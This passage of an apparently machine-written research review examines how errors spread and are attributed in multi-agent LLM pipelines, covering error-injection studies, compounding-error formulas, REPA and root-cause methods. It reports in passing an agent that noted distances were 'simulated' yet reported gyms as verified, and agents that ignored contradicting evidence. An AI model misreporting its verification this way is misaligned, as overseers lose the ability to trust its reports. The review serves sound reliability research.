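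Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between the predicted 10.6% and the measured 16.2% to numbers that the gates missed because an agent had reformatted them, but the escape rates already include those misses, so they can't explain the gap. The formula underestimates how many errors pass every gate and also ignores errors that disappear by themselves. The prediction is fairly close only because these two mistakes partly offset each other. If the 80 unflagged errors disappeared at the same rate as in the pipeline without checks, about 49 would remain, close to the 56 that actually survived.

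The formula is also wrong for pipelines without gates. Every escape rate is then 100%, so it predicts that every error survives, but the measured survival rate was 60.7%. A useful model would need separate probabilities for an agent dropping an error, repairing it and ignoring a correction. It would need further changes for networks in which an agent receives several inputs.

### Do errors grow or fade along a chain?

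Singh and Pawar tracked only the injected values and didn't count the new false claims that agents built on them, so their results don't show whether errors grow, as the word "snowball" suggests. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (*Hallucination Cascade*, 2026) scored every claim in the text and found that errors fade. They had chains of two or three models write and revise texts on ten general topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and all earlier outputs. They ran 250 chains of each length, which produced 1,250 texts.

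Their method splits a text into separate claims, compares each with reference facts and asks a language model how well the claim is supported. The average is a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better, but it isn't the share of false claims. The formula penalizes resemblance to typical errors, and this penalty doesn't fall to zero even for a claim identical to a reference fact. The amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, and a factor below 1 means that errors fade.

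The score fell 16% in the two-agent chains, from 0.413 to 0.345, and 36% in the three-agent chains, from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy, which the team scored separately, fell slightly, from 0.795 to 0.790 in the shorter chains and from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer ones. What happened to individual claims helps to explain how both scores could fall.

| What the next agent did with a claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
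|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened an error | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept an error | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made an error worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted the claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed the meaning in another way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Repair was much more common than harm here, but some of the improvement came from deleting specific claims, which leaves less to penalise in scoring but also gives the reader less information.

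The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 can't be attributed to revision alone, because the model changed at each step. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. GPT-5.3's average score over all its texts (0.4176) exactly matches the average for the first position, and Llama's exactly matches the average for the third.

A separate test varied the order of the models. Final hallucination scores were 0.263 and 0.271 when Llama came last, 0.286 and 0.304 when DeepSeek came last, and 0.326 and 0.338 when GPT-5.3 came last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last, so roughly three fifths of the fall remains when the model is the same. Chains that ended with Llama had the lowest hallucination scores but also the lowest factual accuracy, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had the highest of both. This again suggests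 that low hallucination scores partly reflect cautious or general statements.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, many errors disappear without a dedicated check, and correct information is also lost along the way. They differ in how much the later agents can do to correct an error. A model may know enough about photosynthesis to correct an earlier text from memory, but it's unlikely to remember a particular line in a company's accounts. The agents in the financial pipeline also had to calculate with the wrong value, while those in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains revised a whole text and could discard any part of it. Independent evidence can also help. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, a study of manipulation, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) found that a shift in one agent's judgement shrank by 54% over two handoffs when each agent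 also had the official evidence.

A closer comparison would put the same known errors into both kinds of chain. Jamshidi and colleagues describe tests with injected errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but publish no results from these tests.

### Evidence that later agents don't use

An agent may have evidence of an error and not use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied errors that arose naturally in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier checking gyms noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

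Half of the invented facts reached the visible failure within five steps, while misread or dropped observations took a median of 8.5 steps. This difference is uncertain because the second group has only ten runs. Claude annotated all the runs, and no person has systematically checked the labels. The collections also contain only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents noticed a contradiction, repaired the error and succeeded.

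An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the false information, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the system detected that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the false information that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

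## Can the spread of an error be predicted from how each agent behaves?

In the financial pipeline, multiplying the gates' escape rates gave a misleading estimate of how many errors would survive. Developers often use a similar multiplication to estimate how reliable a whole system is. If each of n steps is right with probability p, all of them are right with probability p^n. By this estimate, ten steps that are each right 95% of the time are all right about 60% of the time (0.95^10 = 0.599).

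*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the assumptions behind this formula: every step has the same accuracy p, and errors are independent and never corrected. It also calculates that a system has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. If these assumptions held, small gains in accuracy would allow much longer tasks.

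The table shows how much depends on them. In every row, the first step is right 95% of the time.

| What happens in a run of ten steps | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and nobody repairs them | 60% |
| All errors fall in the same runs | 95% |
| No run contains more than one error | 50% |
| Errors are independent, and later agents repair half of them | 78% |
| Accuracy falls by one point per step, from 95% to 86% | 37% |

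The second row could occur if all ten steps relied on the same database and that database was wrong 5% of the time. Sharing an input helps a chain like this because the errors fall in the same few runs, but it hurts a system that decides by majority vote. When three agents are each right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 95% of the time if all three repeat the same database's mistakes.

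### The estimate against measured chains

The formula can seem to fit when nobody has measured p. *Less Is More* (2026), a test of chatbots that answer questions about program code, found that an agent using Qwen 72B answered 25.0% of questions correctly, while another approach using the same model answered 58.3%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and the paper suggests that 90% accuracy per step would lead to about 59% success, far above 25.0%. An accuracy of 75% per step would fit the result, but so would many other explanations, and the paper acknowledges that the experiment didn't isolate compounding errors as the cause.

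In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models tasks that involve calls to simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. They tested each task both on its own and in chains of up to 20 tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks predicted that 41.4% of the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. For GPT-5.5, the prediction was 35% and the result was 72.7%. For two-task chains, the prediction and the result were almost identical.

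Part of the 33-point gap comes from the grading. A chain passed if the last task and any earlier steps it depended on were right, so a model could skip or fail some of the others and still pass. Successful runs of 20 tasks used a median of 14 calls. If errors were independent, a chain of seven tasks would score about the observed 74.4%. Seven may be closer than 20 to the number of tasks that affected the grade, but Wan and colleagues didn't test how much of the gap the grading explains.

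They also argue that failures cluster, and the failed runs support this. On the chains that at least some models could complete, 219 runs failed. In 169 of these, the model left the web services in the correct state and failed only on the final answer, for example by giving a wrong value or leaving out a field. All but two of the 169 came from two of the nine simulated environments. An average error rate per step doesn't show this pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, similarly concludes that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

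Accuracy can also fall during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, they edited the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors it contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it. These were single models reading their own mistakes, so agents may not react the same way to errors by other agents.

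Even the number of steps can depend on earlier errors. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may result from an error as well as cause more.

### How REPA follows a difference through a pipeline

A better prediction has to include how each agent reacts to a wrong input and which agents read its output. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that includes both, called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

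They first run the pipeline twice on each question, once normally and once with an injected error, and keep everything else the same. A language model, called the observer, compares what each agent received and wrote in the two runs. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four channels: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

REPA then fits two maps for each agent. The input map estimates how differences in the source material and in earlier agents' outputs combine in what the agent receives. The response map estimates how much of that difference appears in what the agent writes. With four channels, each response map is a four-by-four table, so it can also link a factual error in the input to an irrelevant output. The numbers come from a regression that doesn't allow negative values.

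For a new question, Yu and colleagues measure only the difference at the source. REPA predicts the first agent's output, uses that prediction as input for the next agent, and continues this way to the last agent. If the pipeline contains a loop, each call to an agent counts as a separate agent.

Suppose a pipeline has one channel and three agents, and the source differs by 0.5. The first agent's response is 0.8. The second agent reads only the first, with a link of 0.9. The third reads both, with links of 0.4 from the first and 0.5 from the second. Each agent multiplies the share of the difference that reaches it through a link by its own response.

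| Agent | Calculation | Predicted difference in output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.40 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.4 | 0.34 |

The final difference of 0.34 is the sum of two paths, 0.18 through the second agent and 0.16 directly from the first. A developer could use this to compare repairs. Halving the link between the first two agents would reduce the final difference only to 0.25, because the direct path would still contribute 0.16. Halving the first agent's response would reduce it to 0.17.

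A predicted difference of 0.34 measures how far the two outputs diverge. It is not a 34% chance of a wrong answer, because the outputs can also diverge when an agent corrects something. The observer scores the severity of errors separately to tell these cases apart.

The method's arithmetic also can't represent some behaviour of real pipelines. It has no negative numbers, so it can't show two errors cancelling out, as the undercounted staff figures did in the revenue example. Its maps are linear, so doubling the source difference always doubles the prediction. But a growth rate that is slightly too high doesn't affect the verdict until it crosses the 10% target, and then reverses it. If the source difference is zero, REPA predicts no difference, so it can't anticipate a value that the solver invents from clean inputs, only estimate the effects once that value is present.

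### How accurate are the predictions?

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six kinds of pipeline with three Qwen models. They compared it with a regression that predicts the final difference directly from the source difference, ignoring the agents in between. Rank correlation measures how well each method orders the test conditions from least to most affected, with 1 being a perfect match. The average error is on the scale from 0 to 1.

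| | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, REPA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation, direct regression | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Average error, REPA | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average error, direct regression | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

REPA is much better at ordering the conditions but barely better at predicting the size of the difference. An average error of 0.23 is large compared with a prediction such as 0.34. The ordering is good enough to choose which pipeline to examine first, but the predictions are too inaccurate to tell a customer how often the answer will be wrong.

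Some of REPA's advantage in ranking may come from an uneven comparison. In some conditions the error went to every agent that reads the shared input, and in others it went to only one. REPA has separate terms for these two cases, while the direct regression used one formula for both. Since the two cases had very different effects on accuracy, a direct regression with the case as an added input might have ranked the conditions much better. Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

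The observer is another weak point because, for these results, it also received information about the injected error, though it was told not to treat this as evidence. A later check used a different scoring procedure, so it doesn't validate these scores. In that check, the chosen observer agreed well with two stronger models on changes in factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on hallucination (0.60).

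To test the method on other topics, the team built ErrPropBench-10, which has ten sets of 150 questions. Three sets require facts from several documents, and seven cover subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The average error ranged from 0.02 for DNA to 0.49. On photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well (0.82) but was off by 0.39 on average. All ten sets are question answering, so there is no evidence yet that the method works for pipelines that write code, call tools that change or fill in accounts.

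Yu and colleagues also used the idea in reverse to find a faulty agent. They scored how much each agent's function had declined, subtracted the part that its upstream agents' decline would explain, and suspected the agent with the largest remainder. This method located the fault in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent that had changed most, and reduced the false positive rate from 23% to 5%.

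However, the fault was a disabled first agent that returned a placeholder instead of an answer. The observer in this test checked only for missing content, so it counted a wrong answer as present. If the solver had written 0.450 instead of 0.432, this version of the observer would have detected no error.

### One agent's error or everyone's?

In Yu and colleagues' study, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, averaged over the six pipelines for each model, when the factual error was in the input that all agents shared. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. This is the study's clearest result, and it doesn't depend on REPA's maps. Without the error, the largest model was the most accurate in every pipeline, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received it.

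Agents can contradict one that was misled by a local error because they still have a clean copy of the evidence, but they have nothing to compare a shared error with. A shared error also enters the system in more places, so the two conditions differ in the amount of false information as well as in which agents can detect it.

One agent's mistake can have the same effect as a mistake shared by several agents if later agents depend on it, as they did on the Researcher's figures in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline. Access to the original data helps only if the data are right. In the revenue example, a reporting agent that reads the same outdated staff database as the solver can't tell that the 0.450 figure is wrong.

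### What the 17.2-fold amplification measures

Which agents can check each other's work depends on how they are connected. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on six sets of tasks, with 260 configurations in total. In the independent design, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralized design, the agents debate each other. The hybrid design combines a coordinator with some direct exchange between agents.

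Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4. These "trace-level" factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text of the runs. They are not ratios of wrong answers. The table compares them with the change in wrong answers, calculated here from the average success rates.

| Design | Success rate | Wrong answers relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
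|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent fails on 53.4% of tasks, so no multi-agent design could produce twice as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of multi-agent to single-agent wrong answers at about 1.1 to 1.3.

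It's also unclear what the 17.2 measures. Agents in the independent design never read each other's work, so they can't pass errors on, and when the team classified errors, it found a coordination failure rate of 0% for this design. The design used only 58% more turns than a single agent. In a statistical model of the results, the factor had no significant effect on success once other measures were included, although this is a weak test because each design had one value for all tasks.

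The type of task had a much larger effect. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, the centralized design raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, where the agent has to craft objects in Minecraft in the right order, the same design lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. All designs had the same total budget for reasoning, so dividing a sequential task left each agent with less.

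The breakdown by error type is more relevant to wrong values. The rate of accumulated calculation errors, such as those from rounding or converting units, was 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents, 18.3% in both the centralized and decentralized designs, 23.2% in the independent design and 26.4% in the hybrid. The coordinator in this study was evidently better at noticing missing figures than miscalculated ones, since it reduced omissions of earlier information much more, to 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

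### Chains, groups and hierarchies with one faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. The systems used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, and doesn't explain the difference.

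Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. In one hierarchical system, two agents debate and a third judges, so when one debater is faulty, the judge still sees the other's answer. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only programmer. The comparison supports having a second agent do the same work, but it doesn't show that a hierarchy without such duplication would help. The comparison also included only two systems of each shape, and outside programming, the linear and flat results each come from a single system.

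The faulty agent's position may matter too. Programming accuracy was lower when the faulty agent assigned the work than when it carried the work out (25.3% against 29.3% in one system, and 22.0% against 26.8% in another). With 164 problems, these gaps are only seven or eight problems and could be due to chance.

Inserted errors sometimes improved the result. In one case, an obvious new bug in a program led another agent to request a correction, and the programmer then also fixed an existing bug. Three systems did better when 60% of the lines in a faulty message contained errors than when 40% did, because the other agents noticed the problem. REPA can't represent this, since its predictions always grow with the size of the error.

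### Where the error starts

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed one false statement through six common frameworks for building agents, with three or four agents in each. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted agents that repeated or relied on the statement as having adopted it, but not agents that rejected it. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five frameworks, and an average of 89.2% had in the sixth, a chain. The way agents were connected mainly affected how fast the statement spread. It moved step by step through chains, but reached everyone almost at once where agents shared a conversation or a central agent passed it on.

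These rates are probably much higher than they would be for an ordinary mistake. Xie and colleagues put the statement into the first agent's system instructions, which models learn to follow, and the agent may have had no reason to doubt it. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, where the false number was in an ordinary message, 60.7% of the errors survived.

In two frameworks with a central agent, the infection rate was 100% when the statement started with the central agent, but only 9.7% and 15.9% when it started with a worker. Each system had four agents, so if the rate is the share of agents that adopted the statement, one worker adopting it alone would already give 25%. The lower rates suggest that the worker often ignored the statement or never got a turn, in which case the central agent had nothing to stop.

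Xie and colleagues also describe the spread with an epidemic model. In each round, an agent that holds the statement passes it to each of its readers with probability β and drops it with probability δ. If β is 0.5 and an agent reads two others that both hold the statement, it adopts the statement with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. This calculation again assumes that the two influences are independent.

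They derive a warning sign from this: an error should grow if β × ρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius of the network, ρ, measures how strongly messages feed back into it. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4, and for a central agent with four workers, it is 2. In a one-way chain, ρ is 0 because nothing an agent writes comes back to it. The warning sign therefore never predicts growth in a chain, however readily the agents copy each other. In the team's test with a chain of five agents, the tracked text still reached 92% of them. A pipeline from planner to solver to reporter is usually a one-way chain, so the warning sign is of little use for it. REPA doesn't have this problem because it adds up the paths from the source to the final output and doesn't require the error to keep growing.

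The epidemic model matched the observed spread closely, but this is weak evidence that it can predict spread, because the team chose the two parameters for each network shape to best fit four data points. The agents were also passing on a random codeword, which they had no reason to correct. The best value of β differed between shapes. It was 0.37 when all agents read each other, 0.67 with a central agent and 0.92 in a chain. If β described only how readily an agent accepts a claim, it should have stayed about the same.

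A rate measured in one network may therefore not apply in another. The same may be true of REPA's maps, because Yu and colleagues fitted them separately for each workflow and then predicted results only for new questions in that workflow. A developer who adds an agent or changes which outputs each agent reads may have to measure the agents again.

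## How common are these failures, and how is their source found?

REPA and similar methods estimate the effect of an error once it is in a pipeline, but not how often errors arise in ordinary use. Any rate of occurrence needs a stated denominator. Suppose a pipeline completes 1,000 runs of ten steps each, 200 runs end in a wrong answer, and in 20 of those the solver misread a correct tool result. Those 20 errors are 2% of runs, 10% of failed runs and 0.2% of steps.

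Error-injection experiments can't measure any of these rates, because the experimenter chooses how many errors to insert. Singh and Pawar's survival rate of 60.7%, for example, doesn't measure how often a model writes a wrong number on its own.

The error rate can differ greatly depending on whether one counts runs or individual operations. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked 148 runs by two agent systems, one for research questions and one for software bugs. They found errors in 144 of the runs (97%) but in 575 of the 1,987 logged operations (29%).

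Two of TRAIL's categories are close to the solver errors in the revenue example. "Tool-related" hallucinations include invented tool outputs and false beliefs about what a tool can do, and "tool output misinterpretation" covers misread results. But the most common errors were bad formatting and failure to follow instructions, which made up 353 of the 841 errors (42%). Deshpande and colleagues deliberately provoked some of these by giving the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length. TRAIL also counts errors whether or not they changed the final answer.

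### Failure types in multi-agent systems

Several later studies use MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 runs from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three broad groups: system design issues, such as breaking the task's specification; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and missing or incorrect verification. For a smaller set of more than 200 runs, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 41.8% of failures to system design, 36.9% to misalignment and 21.3% to verification.

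None of the three groups corresponds to a wrong value that began with a correct tool result. An annotator could file the false 0.450 in the revenue example under verification, which would record that nobody caught the error but not where it arose.

Some failure modes are also common in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, whereas repeated steps occurred in more than half of both. Looking only at the failed runs could make repetition seem like a leading cause of failure.

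*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a label for misread tool output or evidence, and lists it among the rarest of 26 labels in 3,211 failed runs. The study's sampling figures allow a rough estimate of its frequency. Random samples of 500 runs contained 95.4% of the labels on average, so about 1.2 labels were missing from each sample. If only the five rarest labels are ever missing, and all five are equally rare, each occurs in about eight of the 3,211 runs, or 0.3%. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

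### The nearest figures for solver errors

None of these studies counts runs in which the tools were right but a wrong intermediate value made the final answer wrong. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest. It reports results for nine models on 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling two sets of records. A language model then assigned one type of failure to each of 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1).

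| Type of failure | Runs, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning about something other than numbers | 22 |
| Wrong method of filtering, joining or adding up data | 16 |
| Correct intermediate result later dropped or contradicted | 7 |
| Key information missed in a file the model had opened | 4 |
| Wrong calculation | 0 |
| Tool result misread | 0 |
| All other types | 25 |

The zeros don't prove that leading models never misread a tool. If misreading a tool were the main failure in 4% of such runs, a sample of 74 would contain no cases about one time in 20. Each run also received only one label, so a misreading could go unrecorded if another mistake was more prominent.

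The figure closest to the exact case is therefore 7 of 74, or 9% (95% interval roughly 5% to 18%). In these runs, the model had the right value and then abandoned it. The 16 data-handling errors probably include wrong intermediate values too. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol subtracted out-of-service rooms from a hotel's total room-nights, which should have stayed fixed. Adding all 16 would raise the share to 31%. Both figures apply only to low-scoring runs on tasks that Benchek and colleagues selected because they were hard.

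Earlier experiments provide other approximations, each of which differs from the exact case in some way.

| What was counted | Share | Difference from the exact case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct intermediate result dropped or contradicted, APEX-Accounting | 7 of 74 low-scoring runs (9%) | The intermediate value was right at first |
| Tool results and reasoning right, conclusion wrong, ReWOO | 11 of 100 wrong answers (11%) | The wrong value is the answer itself |
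| Last calculator output right, answer wrong, three small or older models | 0.9%, 2.8% and 15.9% of failed runs | The wrong value is the answer itself |
| Tool called but its result not used, 17 models in ToolFailBench | 0.7% to 5.5% of all tasks | The tools were simulated, and the share includes successful tasks |

The PHREEQC audit established what the tool had returned more reliably than any of the others, but like them it followed the value only to the final answer. Solver errors of this kind seem to be a minority of failures in most of these tests, though the figures vary too much between models and tasks to give a single rate.

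### A run whose first mistake did not matter

The causes of failures must be found before they can be counted. Failure attribution can aim to identify the responsible agent or the exact step, and the step is usually harder to identify. A step is a decisive error if correcting it would make the answer right, supposing that everything before it stayed fixed and everything after it ran again. *ReCast* (2026) and AgentHallu, by Liu and colleagues, both define the root cause as the earliest decisive error.

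Suppose the solver in the revenue example makes two mistakes. In step 1 it writes the first year's revenue per employee as 0.398 million instead of 0.400, and in step 2 it writes the second year's as 0.450 instead of 0.432. In step 3, the reporting agent calculates the growth and compares it with the 10% target.

| Version of the run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Growth | Verdict in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
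| As logged | 0.398 | 0.450 | 13.1% | met (wrong) |
| Step 1 corrected | 0.400 | 0.450 | 12.5% | met (wrong) |
| Step 2 corrected | 0.398 | 0.432 | 8.5% | missed (right) |

A judge that reads the log and names the first mistake will choose step 1, but step 2 determined the answer. The judge would still get credit for naming the right agent, because the solver wrote both values. This is one reason agent-level scores tend to be higher than step-level scores.

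Tracing dependencies backward from the verdict leads to the growth rate and then to both values. This rules out unrelated mistakes, such as a misspelled company name, but leaves both values as possible sources of the error. Telling them apart requires recalculating with one value corrected at a time.

The rule can also fail to find a sensible answer. If step 1 had been 0.390, correcting step 2 alone would give growth of 10.8%, and correcting step 1 alone would still give 12.5%. The verdict would be wrong either way, so neither mistake is decisive, although together they caused the failure. Writing "missed" in step 3 would fix the answer, but it would mean blaming an agent that calculated correctly from its inputs.

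### How well do models find the source by reading the log?

The usual starting point for comparing methods of finding a failure's source is Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. When results were combined across runs of the hand-built systems, however, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A developer could use this to decide which agent to fix first, although always blaming the busiest agent might sometimes work equally well.

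Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on the 443 AgentHallu runs with wrong answers. The models received the question and the log but not the right answer, so they had to detect the error as well as locate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the step responsible most often, in 41.1% of runs, while eight open models averaged 10.9%, little better than random guessing (8.7%). GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first error it detected, but this used more than three times as many tokens. Accuracy was lower on longer runs, with three models averaging 29.9% on runs of up to five steps and 11.4% on runs of 11 or more.

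How often models locate an error also depends on its type. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 64.4% of reasoning errors, the category that includes miscalculations. The five proprietary models located an average of 11.6% of tool-use errors, such as wrong arguments. (The paper's summary attributes this figure to the best-performing model, but the best score on tool use was 19.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5.) A solver's miscalculation from a correct tool result would therefore count as a reasoning error, which is easier to locate than a tool-use error.

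AgentHallu's scores probably understate accuracy on ordinary logs. Liu and colleagues dropped every run on which four judge models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed, and this removed many easy cases. The labels are also uncertain. Human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. They labelled the runs by reading the logs, so the labels are judgements about what a corrected run would have done.

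The counts in AgentHallu don't show how common each type of failure is, because its developers deliberately balanced the categories. It has 118 runs with reasoning errors and 103 with tool-use errors.

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Atomic to Agentic* that many models could flag a wrong step near the origin of a failure in a maths solution, but not the origin itself.

When logs are long, a judge may also settle on a plausible cause before reading the relevant part. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tried to prevent this with continual search. After the judge's first verdict, three further prompts instruct it to challenge that verdict and look for evidence it hasn't examined. In a control condition, the prompts only instruct it to reconsider.

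They tested continual search on 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens. The judge had to name the type of root cause, and was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false labels. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with continual search, but only to 0.479 in the control, which simply asked the judge again. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 in both conditions.

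Locating the error remained difficult. The task in TELBench is to find the earliest harmful passage in each of 33 research runs. With continual search, Opus 4.8 went from three correct answers to five, and GPT-5.5 from six to eight. On the much shorter Who&When logs, where the judge had already seen most of the evidence, the extra prompts often turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Tracing how one error leads to another

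A judge can also use known links between errors. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre et al., 2026) builds a graph of which types of error tend to lead to which others. The graph links error A to error B only if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs with A than in runs without it.

Suppose misread results occur in 40 of 100 failed runs. Wrong conclusions follow in 30 of those 40, but appear in only 15 of the other 60. The difference in rates is 75% − 25% = 50 percentage points. If the misreading came first in 27 of the 30 runs with both, the weight of the link is the geometric mean of the two shares:

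√(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.67.

Such a link could still be a coincidence, since a hard question might cause both errors. Hou and colleagues test selected links by rewriting the step that contains A and letting a model continue from there. They keep all later tool outputs unchanged, which isolates the effect on the model's reasoning but misses effects that pass through a tool. In the revenue example, if a calculator had computed the 12.5% from the false 0.450, its output would stay at 12.5% even after the 0.450 was corrected.

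The judge first lists the errors it finds in a new run, using the graph as background, then looks again for errors that should follow from them according to the graph. This helps more with naming types of error than with locating them. On TRAIL's research questions, EDGE raised gpt-oss-120B's F1 for error types from 0.26 to 0.37, and its combined score for type and location from 4.6% to 9.5%. On the bug-fixing runs, the combined score stayed at zero. The graph came from all the annotated runs, including the test runs, so the gains might be smaller on new data.

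Other methods, including REPA's fault-finding, follow dependencies within a single run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes ErrorProbe as working backward from a visible symptom and using tools to check each suspected step.

The following scores keep the different tasks apart.

| What the method had to find | Test | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Who&When | Best method in 2025 | 53.5% |
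| Step | Who&When | Best method in 2025 | 14.2% |
| Step | AgentHallu | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log at once | 41.1% |
| Step | AgentHallu | GPT-5, one step at a time | 42.7% |
| Earliest harmful passage | TELBench | GPT-5.5, continual search | 24.2% |
| Type and location of errors | TRAIL, both parts | GPT-5.5, continual search | 20.7% |
| Type and location of errors | TRAIL, research questions | gpt-oss-120B, EDGE | 9.5% |

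The tests differ in length, subject and selection, so the rise from 14.2% to 42.7% doesn't measure progress since 2025. Stronger models than any of these judges now exist, but none of the results would justify assigning blame for an individual failure without a further check.

Model judges also disagree with each other. When *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judges the same final response along with the correct answer, they sometimes named different causes for the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out a faulty test or environment, and leaving the cause "unresolved" if the evidence fits several explanations. The first precaution matters even in careful studies, since some of the PHREEQC questions had wrong answer keys.

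### Replaying the run

The thought experiment behind a decisive error can also be carried out. REFLECT, a method published by Lin and colleagues in 2026, first proposes a faulty step. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), REFLECT then patches that step and replays the run. If the answer becomes correct, this supports the diagnosis.

A single successful replay is weak evidence, however, because language models don't always give the same output. Suppose the solver in the revenue example makes its step 2 mistake in 30% of attempts. If someone corrects the harmless 0.398 and reruns the later steps, the verdict will be right in 70% of replays, and step 1 will seem to be the cause. But replaying the run from the same point without any correction also gives the right verdict in 70% of cases, which shows that correcting step 1 made no difference.

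REFLECT includes two controls of this general kind, a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step many times from the same model, runs the remaining steps each time, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far it has been validated only on synthetic examples in which the cause is known.

### Does blame require a replay?

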